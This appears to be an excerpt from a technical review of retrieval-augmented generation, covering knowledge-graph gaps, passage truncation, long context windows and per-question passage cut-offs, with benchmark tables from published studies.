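If a system gives a correct answer to 60 of 100 questions and includes the hard answer in 24 of those 60, its Hard Hits Rate is 24/60, or 40%. The rate needs to be read alongside Hits@Any, because a system that answers very few questions correctly can still have a high rate.

### Results for six systems

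Zhou, Zhu and colleagues trained three systems (RoG, GNN-RAG and G-Retriever) on BRINK's training questions and tested them alongside three that prompt GPT-3.5 without further training (PoG, ToG and StructGPT). The Hard Hits Rate dropped significantly for all six when the direct triples were missing, even on the simple family trees. It dropped less for RoG and GNN-RAG than for PoG and ToG.

G-Retriever, which selects items by text similarity, is the closest of the six to top-K retrieval. Deleting triples barely changed its results, which were already low on the complete graph because it retrieved so many irrelevant items.

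The table gives results in percent for one trained system, RoG, and one untrained system, PoG. Precision and recall refer to the answers a system gives, and F1 combines the two. The scoring is lenient and would accept "not Barack Obama" as a match for "Barack Obama".

| Measure | RoG, complete graph | RoG, incomplete graph | PoG, complete graph | PoG, incomplete graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 69.5 | 63.0 | 57.6 | 45.3 |
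| F1 | 44.0 | 33.2 | 30.2 | 18.6 |
| Recall | 47.3 | 33.6 | 27.5 | 18.5 |
| Precision | 46.1 | 37.8 | 57.0 | 45.7 |

RoG lost 6.6 points on questions answered and PoG lost 12.3, which fits the claim that training helps. But the advantage nearly disappears on recall, where RoG lost 29% of its recall and PoG lost 33%.

RoG may also have learned the benchmark's patterns during training, since the same mined rules produced the training and test questions. Consistent with this, RoG did worse than PoG on symmetric relations, where the system only has to read a triple such as "A is a sibling of B" in reverse.

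Most failures happened during retrieval. In about 70% of them, the system never found a path that supported the right answer. When asked for the source of New York City's mortgage figures, one system needed a triple stating that the city contains Manhattan and another naming the source for Manhattan. Instead, it retrieved a chain that ran through a phone number to Pace University and answered "Pace University".

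### Replacing names with numbers

In most of these tests, random numbers replaced the entities' names, so that "Barack Obama" might become 39. A model can't recall facts about entity 39 from training, so it has to rely on the graph. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues compared this version with two others, one with real names and one with official Freebase identifiers. Every system scored higher with real names, but official identifiers helped little more than random numbers did.

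They conclude that the models rely heavily on parametric knowledge. That is probably part of the explanation, but names also give clues to a model that hasn't memorized the particular fact. "Jazmyn" is unlikely to be a brother, and "Pace University" is plainly not a person. The experiment doesn't separate these two benefits, but it suggests that a system can look competent on famous people and then do much worse on a company's internal part numbers.

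### A missing fact among irrelevant ones

Irrelevant triples can mislead a generator just as distracting passages do, and a missing triple leaves the right answer with less support. One BRINK question asks for the spouse of the actor Ian Holm. The triple spouse(Penelope Wilton, Ian Holm) had been deleted, but the graph still contained the reverse triple, spouse(Ian Holm, Penelope Wilton), and the retriever found it. The retriever also returned many chains through other award nominees, including one that gives Cate Blanchett's type of union as marriage, and the system answered "Marriage" instead of "Penelope Wilton".

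The remaining triple states the answer directly, so distraction explains this error better than missing knowledge does. Deleting the other triple, which also stated the answer, may have contributed, but the example doesn't include the system's response with both triples present.

### Adding outside text

The most direct remedy is to look for the missing fact elsewhere. *EvoGraph-R1* (2026) describes an agent (a model that chooses its own next step) that can search outside sources as well as the graph. It revises the graph as it works and answers once it judges the evidence adequate. Outside text can supply facts that can't be inferred from the graph, and it keeps details lost when software reduces a sentence to a triple.

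This brings back the problems of document retrieval, including distractors. If the agent misreads a sentence and writes the resulting triple into the graph, later steps may treat the error as an established fact.

### Predicting missing links

A system can also infer missing links from patterns in the graph. *Beyond Explicit Edges* uses a language model to steer the search and embeddings to connect similar entities that have no link in the graph. This can get past a missing link without an outside source. But similar entities may not have the relation needed to answer the question. For example, two actors with similar careers may have similar embeddings without being married to each other.

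Mined rules can also fill gaps, but it is hard to tell their good predictions from their bad ones. Suppose a rule that predicts siblings makes 100 predictions and the graph confirms 30. Ordinary confidence is 30%, because it makes a closed-world assumption and counts the other 70 as wrong. AMIE3 also computes a more lenient confidence that ignores predictions about people for whom the graph lists no siblings. If 25 of the 70 concern such people, the lenient confidence is 30/75, or 40%. We can't tell from either figure which of the 70 unconfirmed predictions are true, so adding them all could add many errors to the graph.

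### Letting the model supply the fact

Generate-on-Graph, the system that Xu and colleagues propose, fills gaps in the graph with the language model's parametric knowledge. To find the time zone of Apple's headquarters, it first searches the graph and finds that the headquarters is in Cupertino. It then searches for Cupertino and finds that the city is in California and borders Palo Alto, but finds no time zone. The model then generates the missing triple several times, using the related triples as hints, and is finally prompted to select the versions most likely to be correct.

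The table shows the percentage of questions for which the system's first answer was correct.

| Question set and model | Complete graph | 40% of key triples deleted | No graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| ComplexWebQuestions, GPT-3.5 | 55.7 | 44.3 | 38.8 |
| ComplexWebQuestions, GPT-4 | 75.2 | 60.4 | 55.6 |
| WebQuestionsSP, GPT-3.5 | 78.7 | 66.6 | 62.6 |
| WebQuestionsSP, GPT-4 | 84.4 | 80.3 | 75.7 |

Even the damaged graph raised scores by 4 to 5.5 points compared with using no graph. ToG, which explores the graph but does not write new triples, scored lower in all four damaged-graph tests. With GPT-3.5 on ComplexWebQuestions, it scored 37.9%, slightly below the 38.8% that Xu and colleagues report for step-by-step reasoning with no graph.

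The step that writes new triples explains little of this advantage. In a separate comparison on the damaged ComplexWebQuestions graph, the system scored 50.6% with that step and 48.6% without it. Most of the gain over ToG seems to come from better searching. A simpler method, which samples several chains of reasoning without a graph and takes the most common answer, scored 45.4% on ComplexWebQuestions, slightly more than Generate-on-Graph did with GPT-3.5 and the damaged graph. When 60% or more of the key triples were missing, Generate-on-Graph also scored below ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

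The new risk is that the model invents a fact. Xu and colleagues found that some correct answers were marked wrong because they used a different name. Most of the other errors were final answers that the collected evidence did not support. The checking step offers limited protection, because a model that gets a fact wrong may also approve it. The method is also a poor fit for private data, which the model never saw in training.

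### Searching for another path

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *GR-Agent*, built an agent that looks for indirect evidence in the graph itself. It works in three steps, which it can repeat:

1. It lists sequences of relations that start from the entity in the question, up to a chosen length. For Justin Bieber and a length of two, one of them is "has parent, has son".
2. It fills in the entities along the promising sequences. This one leads from Justin to Jeremy and then to Jaxon.
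3. It answers from the completed paths, or extends the search if they are not enough.

With GPT-4o-mini, GR-Agent did better than the other untrained systems on both test graphs, Family and FB15k-237, and its performance fell less when triples were missing. On FB15k-237 it also had the best overall balance of Hits@Any and F1, ahead of the trained systems RoG and GNN-RAG. Recovering deleted facts remained difficult. Its Hard Hits Rate on FB15k-237 was 63.6% for symmetric relations, compared with 50.0% for PoG, so even when it only had to reverse a triple, it left out the hard answer in more than a third of the questions it otherwise got right. RoG had a higher Hard Hits Rate on most rule types.

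Part of GR-Agent's advantage may come from instructing the model that graphs are always incomplete and that it should not expect a direct triple. The other untrained systems kept their original prompts. A longer search also takes more computation. In WebQuestionsSP, the typical entity in a question has more than 400 neighbors in the graph, so each further step can multiply the number of paths to consider.

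The main risk is that the graph contains a path that supports the wrong conclusion. *GR-Agent*, for example, proposes to infer that Brad Bieber is Justin's uncle from two triples, which state that Brad has a son, Jaxon, and that Jaxon has a brother, Justin. Those triples would normally make Brad Justin's father. BRINK-style tests cannot measure how often an agent should have abstained instead of trusting such a path, because the researchers kept a path to the expected answer for every deleted fact.

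## What is lost when the retrieved passages do not fit in the prompt?

When the K retrieved passages do not fit in the prompt, the model may not see evidence that the retriever found, and often no error message reports the loss.

Take a model with a context window of 8,192 tokens. The instructions and the question use 700 tokens, and the developer reserves 1,000 for the answer, which has to fit in the same window. That leaves

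8,192 − 700 − 1,000 = 6,492 tokens

for passages. A search with K = 10 returns ten passages of 800 tokens each, or 8,000 tokens, so only eight whole passages fit. Suppose the only gold passage ranks ninth. Recall at 10 is 100%, but the generator never receives the answer. The figure that matters for this prompt is recall at 8, which is 0%.

The prompt is 1,508 tokens too long, and which part is lost depends on where the software cuts it. Suppose the prompt has 600 tokens of instructions, then the passages in order of rank, then a 100-token question.

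| Where the software cuts | What it removes | Passage 1 | Passage 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the passage list | Passage 10 and most of passage 9 | Kept | First 92 tokens left |
| Start of the passage list | Passage 1 and most of passage 2 | Lost | Kept |
| End of the whole prompt | The question, passage 10 and most of passage 9 | Kept | First 192 tokens left |
| Start of the whole prompt | The instructions, passage 1 and part of passage 2 | Lost | Kept |

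Cutting from the start keeps the gold passage in this example, but it removes the top-ranked passage, which is usually the most likely to hold the answer. It can also remove an instruction to abstain when evidence is missing. A developer can avoid the worst of these outcomes by counting tokens in advance and leaving out whole passages from the bottom of the ranking, although this still loses passage 9.

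### Where software cuts text

Truncation can happen before anyone asks a question. An embedding model accepts a limited number of tokens, and if a passage is longer, its embedding represents only part of it. Google's service accepts 2,048 tokens per text, and Google Cloud's *Get text embeddings* states that by default "any excess is silently truncated". Developers can check a field in the response to see whether this happened.

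Other limits are much lower. Sentence Transformers' *Computing Embeddings*, the guide to an open-source library, says that the library's models keep only the first part of a long text. The model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 keeps the first 256 tokens. Superlinked's *all-MiniLM-L6-v2*, a vendor's page updated in August 2026, calls it the most downloaded embedding model on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site.

With this kind of truncation, the text beyond the limit stays in the knowledge base. The generator would still receive it if the search returned the passage, but it cannot help the search find the passage. Suppose a developer splits documents the way OpenAI does by default, into 800-token passages that start 400 tokens apart, and embeds them with a 256-token limit. The embeddings cover the first 256 of every 400 tokens and miss the other 144, so about 36% of the document has no effect on any embedding,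 despite the overlap between passages.

Raising the embedding model's token limit may not help. In the Hugging Face discussion *"max_seq_length": 512 in sentence_bert_config.json*, a test of all-MiniLM-L6-v2 gave a ranking score of 0.597 out of 1 with a 32-token limit and 0.513 with a 128-token limit. The suggested reason is that the model was trained mostly on short texts. Splitting documents into passages that the model can embed in full is safer.

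Some services return an error instead of cutting the text. NVIDIA's *Create embedding* lists this as the default, but developers can choose to discard the start or end of the text. Ollama, a program for running models on one's own hardware, truncates by default and returns an error only if the developer turns truncation off. The user shuaiscott reported a bug in *Ollama version doesn't properly truncate tokens to 512 max*, where one model returned an embedding of all zeros for any text over 512 tokens. Such a vector has an inner product of 0 with every question, so its score carries no information about the passage.

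Rerankers have length limits too. According to Cohere's *Best Practices for using Rerank*, the company's Rerank 5 models have a window of 32,768 tokens for the question and document together, but by default they cut each document to 4,096 tokens, or about six pages by Cohere's own conversion. An 800-token passage fits, but a relevant section near the end of a long report would not affect the report's score. Cohere also warns developers to watch the order of fields in structured records, because the last fields are cut first.

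Text can next be lost when software assembles the prompt. LlamaIndex, a toolkit for building RAG systems, documents several ways to do this in *Response Synthesizer*. One mode shortens the passages to fit a single prompt and "may lose detail due to truncation". The default mode divides text that is too long among several prompts and revises the answer after each one, which avoids the loss but takes more calls to the model. OpenAI's older file search tool returned fewer passages when they exceeded its token budget. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, that budget was 4,000 tokens, exactly enough for five passages of the default size.

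Finally, the server that runs the generator may set a smaller window than the model supports, because a longer one takes more memory. Ollama's *Context length* gives a default of about 4,000 tokens on graphics hardware with less than 24 GiB of memory, 32,000 with up to 48 GiB and 256,000 above that. Docker can run models with different engines, and its *Configuration options* lists a default of 4,096 tokens for llama.cpp and the model's full window for vLLM. In the example above, a window of 4,096 would leave 2,396 tokens for passages. Three passages need 2,400, so only two would fit.

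Servers differ in how they handle a prompt that is too long. FAUN.dev's course lesson *Silent Truncation* explains that Ollama drops the oldest messages, keeps system messages where it can and records the cut only in a debugging log. OpenAI's Responses interface returns an error by default, but RubyDoc.info's *Module* page describes a truncation option that instead drops items from the beginning of the conversation. In *Ultra Aggressive Truncation Behavior*, a user reported that this option cut conversations to about 72,000 tokens once they passed about 75,000, although the models could take far more. Truncation in either system can remove passages retrieved early in a conversation before the user asks a question that depends on them.

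### Adding facts to models with short inputs

Researchers faced this problem before prompts were long enough to hold ten passages. BERT, a language model from 2018, accepts at most 512 tokens. K-BERT, a 2020 extension, inserts facts from a knowledge graph into a sentence before BERT processes it, so every added fact leaves less room for the original text.

In *Knowledge Graph Fusion for Language Model Fine-tuning*, Bhana and van Zyl (2022) adapted K-BERT to English and used it to sort news articles into four categories. Their system found names in each article, looked them up in Wikidata and inserted the facts closest in meaning to the text. They limited the input to 128 tokens to save computing power, so the added facts could cause the end of the article to be cut off.

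To measure the damage, researchers tested knowledge-gating, a rule that adds facts only when there is room for them. They also had people choose the facts by hand. Without any added facts, BERT sorted 94.60% of articles correctly, averaged over ten runs.

| How the facts were chosen | Facts may push out text | Facts added only if they fit |
|---|---|---|
| By similarity | 94.65 | 94.69 |
| By hand | 95.24 | 95.23 |

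Protecting the original text made almost no difference, and neither score in the first row is significantly better than BERT's. Choosing better facts raised accuracy by about 0.6 points, even when those facts displaced part of the article. For this task, irrelevant facts were a bigger problem than truncation. This may not hold for question answering, because the opening of a news article usually reveals its category, while the answer to a question may be in a single sentence near the end.

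In *Kformer*, Yao, Huang and colleagues (2022) proposed keeping the retrieved text out of the input. They tested this on MedQA, a set of four-option questions from US medical board exams, with textbooks as the knowledge base. They estimated that concatenating the passages with the question leaves room for only about ten pieces of evidence.

Kformer adds the evidence to the model's MLPs, the components that process each token separately. Leaving out some constants, an MLP computes

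MLP(h) = f(h · Aᵀ) · B,

where h is the list of numbers for a token, f is a fixed function, and A and B are tables of numbers learned in training. Each row of A acts as a pattern. The better h matches that pattern, the more of the corresponding row of B goes into the output. Kformer converts each retrieved text into one extra row of A and one extra row of B in the top three layers. Twenty texts add twenty rows to each table and take up no space in the input.

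Kformer saves space by representing each text as the average of its token embeddings, but this loses detail. The average ignores word order, so "fever causes dehydration" and "dehydration causes fever" get the same representation.

Kformer answered 30.01% of the MedQA test questions correctly, compared with 29.77% for concatenation and 27.41% with no retrieved text. The test set has 1,273 questions (Yao and colleagues list 12,723, which is the size of the whole dataset), so Kformer's lead over concatenation is three questions. Its accuracy also fell when it received more than 20 texts, so less relevant evidence still did harm even with the length limit removed.

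### How much evidence does truncation remove?

Joren and colleagues cut the retrieved text for questions from FreshQA, MuSiQue and HotpotQA to its first 2,000, 6,000 or 10,000 tokens, then measured how often it still held enough information to answer the question. The share of questions with enough information rose modestly between 2,000 and 6,000 tokens and barely changed between 6,000 and 10,000.

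Truncation therefore explains few of the failures in these datasets. Only 44% of the questions in HotpotQA's development set had sufficient context, and a higher token limit would have helped hardly any of the others. But there may have been little text left to add, since each HotpotQA question came with five passages and each MuSiQue question with 20 short ones. The result is weak evidence about questions that need dozens of passages, such as those in HoloBench that ask for complete lists.

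Where the text is cut also matters, because a row of figures may be useless without its column headings. When Joren and colleagues shortened the web pages for FreshQA, they kept sentences and tables whole where possible and repeated the column headings whenever they had to split a large table.

### Reading the passages separately

A system can avoid a single long prompt by having the model process each passage separately. Izacard and Grave introduced one such method, Fusion-in-Decoder, in 2020. The model's encoder takes one passage at a time, together with the question, and turns the text into one vector per token, so its length limit applies to each passage and not to the total. The system then joins all the vectors and gives them to the model's decoder, which uses them to write the answer.

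Encoding the passages separately also saves computation. In an encoder, every token exchanges information with every other token in the same input, so one text of 8,000 tokens has 64 million pairs, while ten texts of 800 tokens have 6.4 million in total. Izacard and Grave used 100 passages of up to 250 tokens each. Going from 10 passages to 100 raised accuracy by about 3.5 points on Natural Questions and 6 on TriviaQA.

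In exchange, the encoder cannot relate one passage to another, so the decoder has to make every connection between them. The method also requires a model that has a separate encoder and is trained to work this way. Most current language models have only a decoder, and developers cannot rebuild a closed commercial model.

REPLUG, a 2023 method, leaves the generator unchanged. As Joren and colleagues describe it, the system runs the model once per passage, with that passage placed before the question, and combines the output probabilities. For each token of the answer, it averages them with weights based on the passages' similarity scores, much as the original RAG did. The context window only has to hold one passage at a time, but ten passages require ten runs, and the developer needs access to the model's token probabilities.

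REPLUG is poorly suited to questions that require combining facts from different passages. If one passage names Jane Austen as the author of *Lady Susan* and another gives Austen's birthplace, no run receives both. Distractors can also outweigh the gold passage. Suppose ten passages have equal weight. The gold passage gives the right answer a probability of 0.9, while each of the other nine gives the right answer 0 and the same wrong answer 0.2. The average is then 0.09 for the right answer and 0.18 for the wrong one. Weighting by similarity reduces this risk only if the gold passage scores well above the distractors.

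LlamaIndex offers a simpler version that has the model answer the question using each passage separately and returns all the answers together. It doesn't need token probabilities, but the user has to decide which answer to believe.

### Shortening the passages

Another option is to shorten the passages. If the system in the opening example halved each passage, all ten would take 4,000 tokens and fit easily.

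Pruning deletes the sentences that seem irrelevant to the question. In *Provence* (2025), Chirkova, Formal and colleagues trained one model to both rerank and prune passages. The model processes the question together with a whole passage and labels each token as useful or not. The system then keeps each sentence in which most tokens are labeled useful. This context lets the model keep a useful sentence that refers to its subject only as "she". In the researchers' tests, pruning caused little or no loss in answer quality across several subject areas, and it added almost no computation to a system that already used a reranker.

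Like REPLUG, pruning can fail because the model processes each passage without the others. The sentence with Austen's birthplace may look irrelevant to a question that mentions only *Lady Susan*, and if the pruner deletes that sentence, the generator cannot use it.

Compression replaces the text with a few vectors that the generator has been trained to use. *PISCO* (Louis, Déjean and Clinchant, 2025) reduced passages to a sixteenth of their length and lost at most 3% in accuracy on a range of question-answering tasks. At that rate, ten 800-token passages would take up the space of 500 tokens. This is far less drastic than Kformer's method, which averages each text into a single vector. But the generator needs extra training to use the compressed vectors, which rules out most closed models, and a person cannot read them to check what evidence the answer relied on.

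### Where truncation still occurs in 2026

Ten passages of 800 tokens fit easily in the windows of current commercial models, so the opening example now applies mainly to local servers with small default windows. Systems that search repeatedly can still run out of space. Ten searches that each return ten such passages produce 80,000 tokens, which is more than the 64,000-token window Ollama recommends as a minimum for agents and web search, and more than the level at which the OpenAI user reported automatic cuts.

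Even with a larger generator window, the embedding models and rerankers earlier in the system have their own limits and can still ignore part of a text.

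## Does a larger context window solve the problem?

A context window of a million tokens solves part of the problem. It prevents most truncation, and a small knowledge base can fit entirely in the prompt, so nobody has to choose K. In recent comparisons, models that received the full text did better on questions that combine several facts. But large collections still don't fit, long prompts cost much more, and length can lower accuracy even when the extra text is blank.

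### What fits in a million tokens?

The developer page for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a context window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which an answer can use up to 128,000, leaving 922,000 for the input. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra has the same limits, according to TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra launch* (2026). Anthropic lists a million tokens for all its current Claude models, including the small Haiku 5.5. Google lists an input limit of 1,048,576 tokens for its 2025 model Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the vendor CometAPI reports the same limit for the newer Gemini 3.7 Flash.

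An input of 922,000 tokens can hold about 1,150 passages of 800 tokens each, so K could be more than a hundred times the usual ten. Google Cloud's *Long context* goes further and recommends "just putting all of the tokens into the context window" as the default starting point.

That advice works only for small collections. A million tokens is about 555,000 words, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). The 100,000 tokens of text behind each HoloBench question would easily fit in a window of that size. MultiHop-RAG, a set of questions about 609 news articles, would need a larger one, because the articles total 1.2 million tokens, according to *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues, 2026). The version of Wikipedia that Karpukhin and colleagues searched has about 2.1 billion words and would fill nearly 3,800 million-token windows.

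Cost is the other limit. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 both cost $8 per million input tokens (Willison, 2026, *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*). OpenAI doubles the input price of the whole request if the request exceeds 272,000 tokens. In March 2026, Anthropic announced a flat per-token rate for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 (*1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6*). The table shows the input cost of one question, on the assumption that the flat rate also applies to Fable 5.2.

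| Prompt | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten passages (8,000 tokens) | $0.06 | $0.06 |
| 100,000 tokens | $0.80 | $0.80 |
| 900,000 tokens | $14.40 | $7.20 |
| 900,000 tokens, already cached | $0.72 | $0.18 |

With caching, the provider stores its processing of a text, so later questions about the same text cost less. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives a price of $0.20 per million cached tokens. This makes a full window affordable for a stable collection that gets many questions, though it still costs about three times as much as ten uncached passages. Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, starts at $0.10 per million tokens, so a prompt of 900,000 tokens could cost as little as nine cents.

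### Evidence that a search misses

The extra money buys complete evidence. Each answerable MultiHop-RAG question needs two to four facts from different articles. Banerjee and colleagues split the articles into passages of 256 tokens and searched them with a current OpenAI embedding model. With K = 10, the search found at least one needed fact for 82% of questions, but every needed fact for only 19%.

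Raising K closes this gap slowly when the evidence doesn't resemble the question. In another of their tests, a long text contains the sentence "Then Stuart mentioned that he has been vegan for years", and the question asks which character cannot eat Brandade, a dish made with fish. In a version with two relevant sentences in a million characters of text, K had to reach 920 before the search returned both, and those 920 items made up more than a fifth of the text. A developer might as well include the whole text then, provided the model can use a prompt that long.

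### Harm from length alone

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tested whether a long prompt hurts performance even when the model can find the evidence. They split each short problem into evidence and a question, then put the evidence at the start of the prompt and the question at the end, with filler in between.

In one task, the models were given the values of 50 variables and had to add three of them. The other tasks came from standard tests of math word problems (GSM8K), multiple-choice questions (MMLU) and programming (HumanEval). In separate runs, Du and colleagues asked the models to repeat the evidence and the question word for word, and counted any difference from the original as a failure.

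They compared three kinds of filler: essays by the investor Paul Graham, whitespace (which carries almost no information) and masked text. The model could not attend to the masked text, so it processed only the evidence and the question, separated by a gap. The table shows how many percentage points two open models lost or gained with about 30,000 tokens of filler.

| Model and task | Accuracy without filler | Essays | Whitespace | Masked text | Exact recitation, with essays |
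|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, variable sums | 96.0 | −85.0 | −48.0 | −50.0 | −17.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 87.8 | −12.3 | −7.0 | −19.6 | −10.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 63.2 | −24.2 | −20.2 | −21.1 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HumanEval | 57.3 | −47.6 | −31.7 | −50.0 | −10.8 |
| Mistral-7B, variable sums | 68.0 | −66.0 | −28.0 | −34.0 | −1.0 |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 70.6 | −34.2 | −30.0 | −15.1 | −10.7 |
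| Mistral-7B, MMLU | 54.1 | −20.3 | −14.0 | −11.8 | −28.9 |
| Mistral-7B, HumanEval | 34.8 | −34.8 | −11.0 | −7.9 | +9.5 |

Du and colleagues summarize the losses as 13.9% to 85%, although the smallest loss with essays at this length is 12.3 points. The clearest case is Llama on MMLU, which could still recite 97% of the problems exactly even though its accuracy fell from 63% to 39%. Mistral recited the variable lists almost as well as before, but its accuracy on the sums fell from 68% to 2%. In several other rows recitation also got worse, so part of the loss there may come from failing to find the evidence.

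Differences of a few points mean little here because each experiment ran only once, and Mistral's GSM8K score without any filler ranged from 64.2% to 70.6% across experiments.

The losses with masked text are the surprising ones, because the model attended to the same words as in the short prompt and only the distance between the evidence and the question had grown. Du and colleagues connect this with earlier work on how training biases models toward some positions over others.

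Du and colleagues also put the whitespace before the evidence, so that the evidence stayed next to the question. The two models still lost 7 to 20 points at 30,000 tokens, and the researchers conclude that the length of the input itself caused the loss. There may instead be two effects. Both models track position through the distance between tokens, so blank text before the evidence should matter mainly because it draws some attention. The masked gap draws no attention but adds distance. Du and colleagues didn't report a test that removed both effects at once.

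### Uneven results for commercial models

Du and colleagues tested three commercial models with whitespace only, and these held up much better. With 30,000 tokens of whitespace, GPT-4o lost nothing on the variable sums, 1 point on MMLU, 3.1 on HumanEval and 7 on GSM8K. Gemini 2.0 also lost nothing on the sums and gained 6.2 points on GSM8K. Its worst result was an 11-point loss on HumanEval with 7,500 tokens, but the loss shrank to 1.8 points with 30,000, which a steady effect of length would not explain.

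The results for the third model, a version of Claude, are hard to trust. Its rows for variable sums and HumanEval contain the same four numbers, which suggests a copying error. Its MMLU score fell from 82.2% to 14.6%. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the model probably stopped answering in the requested format.

### Reciting the evidence before answering

Du and colleagues propose a simple remedy. The model first copies out the relevant text. The system then starts a new prompt that contains only this copy and the question, so the model answers from a short context.

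On GSM8K with about 26,000 tokens of essays as filler, the method raised Mistral's accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%. Accuracy also rose without the filler, from 70.6% to 76.2%, so some of that gain has another cause. GPT-4o gained less on RULER, a long-context benchmark that includes questions over many documents. On the harder of two question sets, its score rose from 68.4% to 72.4% with 32,000 tokens and from 63.2% to 65.4% with 128,000.

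This remedy is a form of retrieval in which the model chooses the passages, without a fixed K. The second step can't use evidence that the model fails to copy, and the system must still process the long prompt. Du and colleagues left the open models out of the RULER test because failing to copy the evidence lowered those models' scores.

Banerjee and colleagues tried a lighter method, asking models to cite the line numbers of their evidence along with the answer. On texts of 300,000 to 900,000 characters, like the one about Stuart, this raised the accuracy of the Claude Sonnet and Gemini models by 9 to 19 points. It did not help the open model GPT-OSS-120B. It also made no measurable difference on an easier test, where the models already scored near 100%.

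### Does the position of the evidence still matter?

Du and colleagues put their evidence at the start because *Lost in the Middle* (2023) had found that models use information in the middle of a prompt less well than information at either end. *Route Before Retrieve* (2026) reports that the effect persisted in models that read whole documents in LaRA, a 2025 benchmark of eleven models on novels, papers and reports.

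A passage's position may matter less in a top-K prompt than in tests with one planted fact. A position that weakens the influence of a passage containing the answer also weakens that of a distractor, and a real prompt usually contains both. Reordering passages to suit the model can therefore help with one question and hurt with another, depending on which kind of passage ends up where it has the most influence.

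Any blind spot in the newest models is small, at least on simple tasks. In OpenAI's MRCR test, a long conversation contains eight nearly identical requests, and the model has to reproduce the response to a particular one. OpenAI's announcement of *GPT-6 Astra* gives these scores.

| Length of the conversation | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 256,000 to 512,000 tokens | 91.5% | 100.0% |
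| 512,000 to 1 million tokens | 73.8% | 96.3% |

MRCR tests whether a model can find and copy text, which is close to the recitation Llama could still manage when its accuracy collapsed. A high score therefore doesn't rule out the harm that Du and colleagues measured. A second test, by Banerjee and colleagues, comes closer to doing so because the model has to combine two facts from different places in the text. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash scored at least 98% at every length up to a million characters, or roughly 200,000 tokens. But the surrounding sentences were about unrelated subjects, which made the task much easier than picking the right facts out of similar passages.

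### Full text compared with retrieval

Providing the full text works better than retrieval for questions that compare or combine facts, as long as the material fits in the context window. Retrieval is good enough for single facts and seems safer when the answer is missing.

On 50 MultiHop-RAG questions, Banerjee and colleagues compared ten retrieved passages with a long prompt of about 241,000 characters. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 60% with retrieval to 86% with the long prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 48% to 82%, and Gemini 3 Flash's from 44% to 78%. These gaps exaggerate the benefit of long prompts because the retriever had to search all 609 articles, whereas the long prompt always included the articles with the answer, plus 20 others.

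Their second comparison is fairer because both methods drew on the same eleven research papers. Each question identified its paper only as a reader might remember it, by an author's surname or a few words of the title. A language model graded the answers from 0 to 1. The table covers the 38 questions answerable from the papers.

| Model | Full text | Three passages | Three passages with titles and abstracts restored |
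|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.605 | 0.500 | 0.553 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.671 | 0.500 | 0.539 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.697 | 0.474 | 0.566 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.592 | 0.513 | 0.474 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.658 | 0.487 | 0.539 |

All five models did better with the full text than with retrieved passages. Restoring the titles and abstracts helped four of them, so part of the problem is that a passage from the middle of a paper doesn't show who wrote it. But retrieval supplied only three passages (K = 3), compared with eleven whole papers, and with GPT-5, full text beat the better retrieval method by only about two of the 38 questions. Three open models showed the same pattern on 200 questions, with full text leading by 0.07 to 0.24.

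When Banerjee and colleagues added 12 questions that the papers could not answer, the overall scores for retrieval and full text looked about even. Models refused 24% to 40% of the answerable questions with retrieval, compared with 13% to 18% with the full text. Refusing was a mistake on those questions but happened to be correct on the other 12.

LaRA had similar results. According to *Route Before Retrieve*, it found that full text was better for reasoning and comparison, while retrieval was better for refusing to answer and for detecting hallucinations (statements the text doesn't support). The finding on refusals is consistent with that of Foo and colleagues, whose model abstained less often when given the whole knowledge base than when given five entries.

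Extra text helps little when a question asks for a single fact. GPT-4o's accuracy on TriviaQA did not improve when Taguchi and colleagues gave it fifty times as much text. Systems such as Self-Route therefore choose between retrieval and full text for each question.

*LongR* (2026) also reports better results with full text than with retrieval. It trained a model to consult the evidence in a long prompt while reasoning, and this model beat both ordinary retrieval and an agent that searched repeatedly on LongBench v2, a test of reasoning over long documents. The paper suggests that passages similar to the question can leave out the context needed to connect them. However, some of the ordinary retrieval baselines ran without step-by-step reasoning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of retrieval.

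### One long prompt or several short ones?

Retrieved documents can also be split across several prompts instead of being placed in one large window. In *The Laws of Context Allocation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave the model 24 retrieved documents for questions with many valid answers, either in one prompt or as twelve prompts of two. Together, the twelve prompts covered 14.4 percentage points more of the correct answers than the single prompt.

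The model's reliance on each document was measured by removing that document and calculating how much less likely the same response became. Reliance fell as prompts grew, at a rate equivalent to about 38% for each doubling of the number of documents. This is consistent with the idea that attention is spread too thin in longer prompts.

The comparison favors the short prompts in one respect, since twelve responses can mention more answers than a single response can. Short prompts also suit questions whose answers are in separate documents but, as with REPLUG, the model cannot combine facts from different prompts.

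## Can the number of passages be set for each question?

Several methods choose a separate cut-off for each question, and most of them shorten the prompt considerably. However, a carefully chosen fixed K is often about as accurate, and most of the methods still return passages when nothing in the knowledge base is relevant.

### Where to stop reading a ranked list

Search engines had this problem before language models did. Researchers call it ranked-list truncation, which *Choppy* (2020) defines as finding the right cut-off k for a list of search results. An earlier method, BiCut (2019), uses a neural network to decide at each position in the list whether to continue or stop. *Choppy* criticizes BiCut's training for ignoring that a list can end at only one position. Its own transformer model improved on BiCut by a relative 11.5%.

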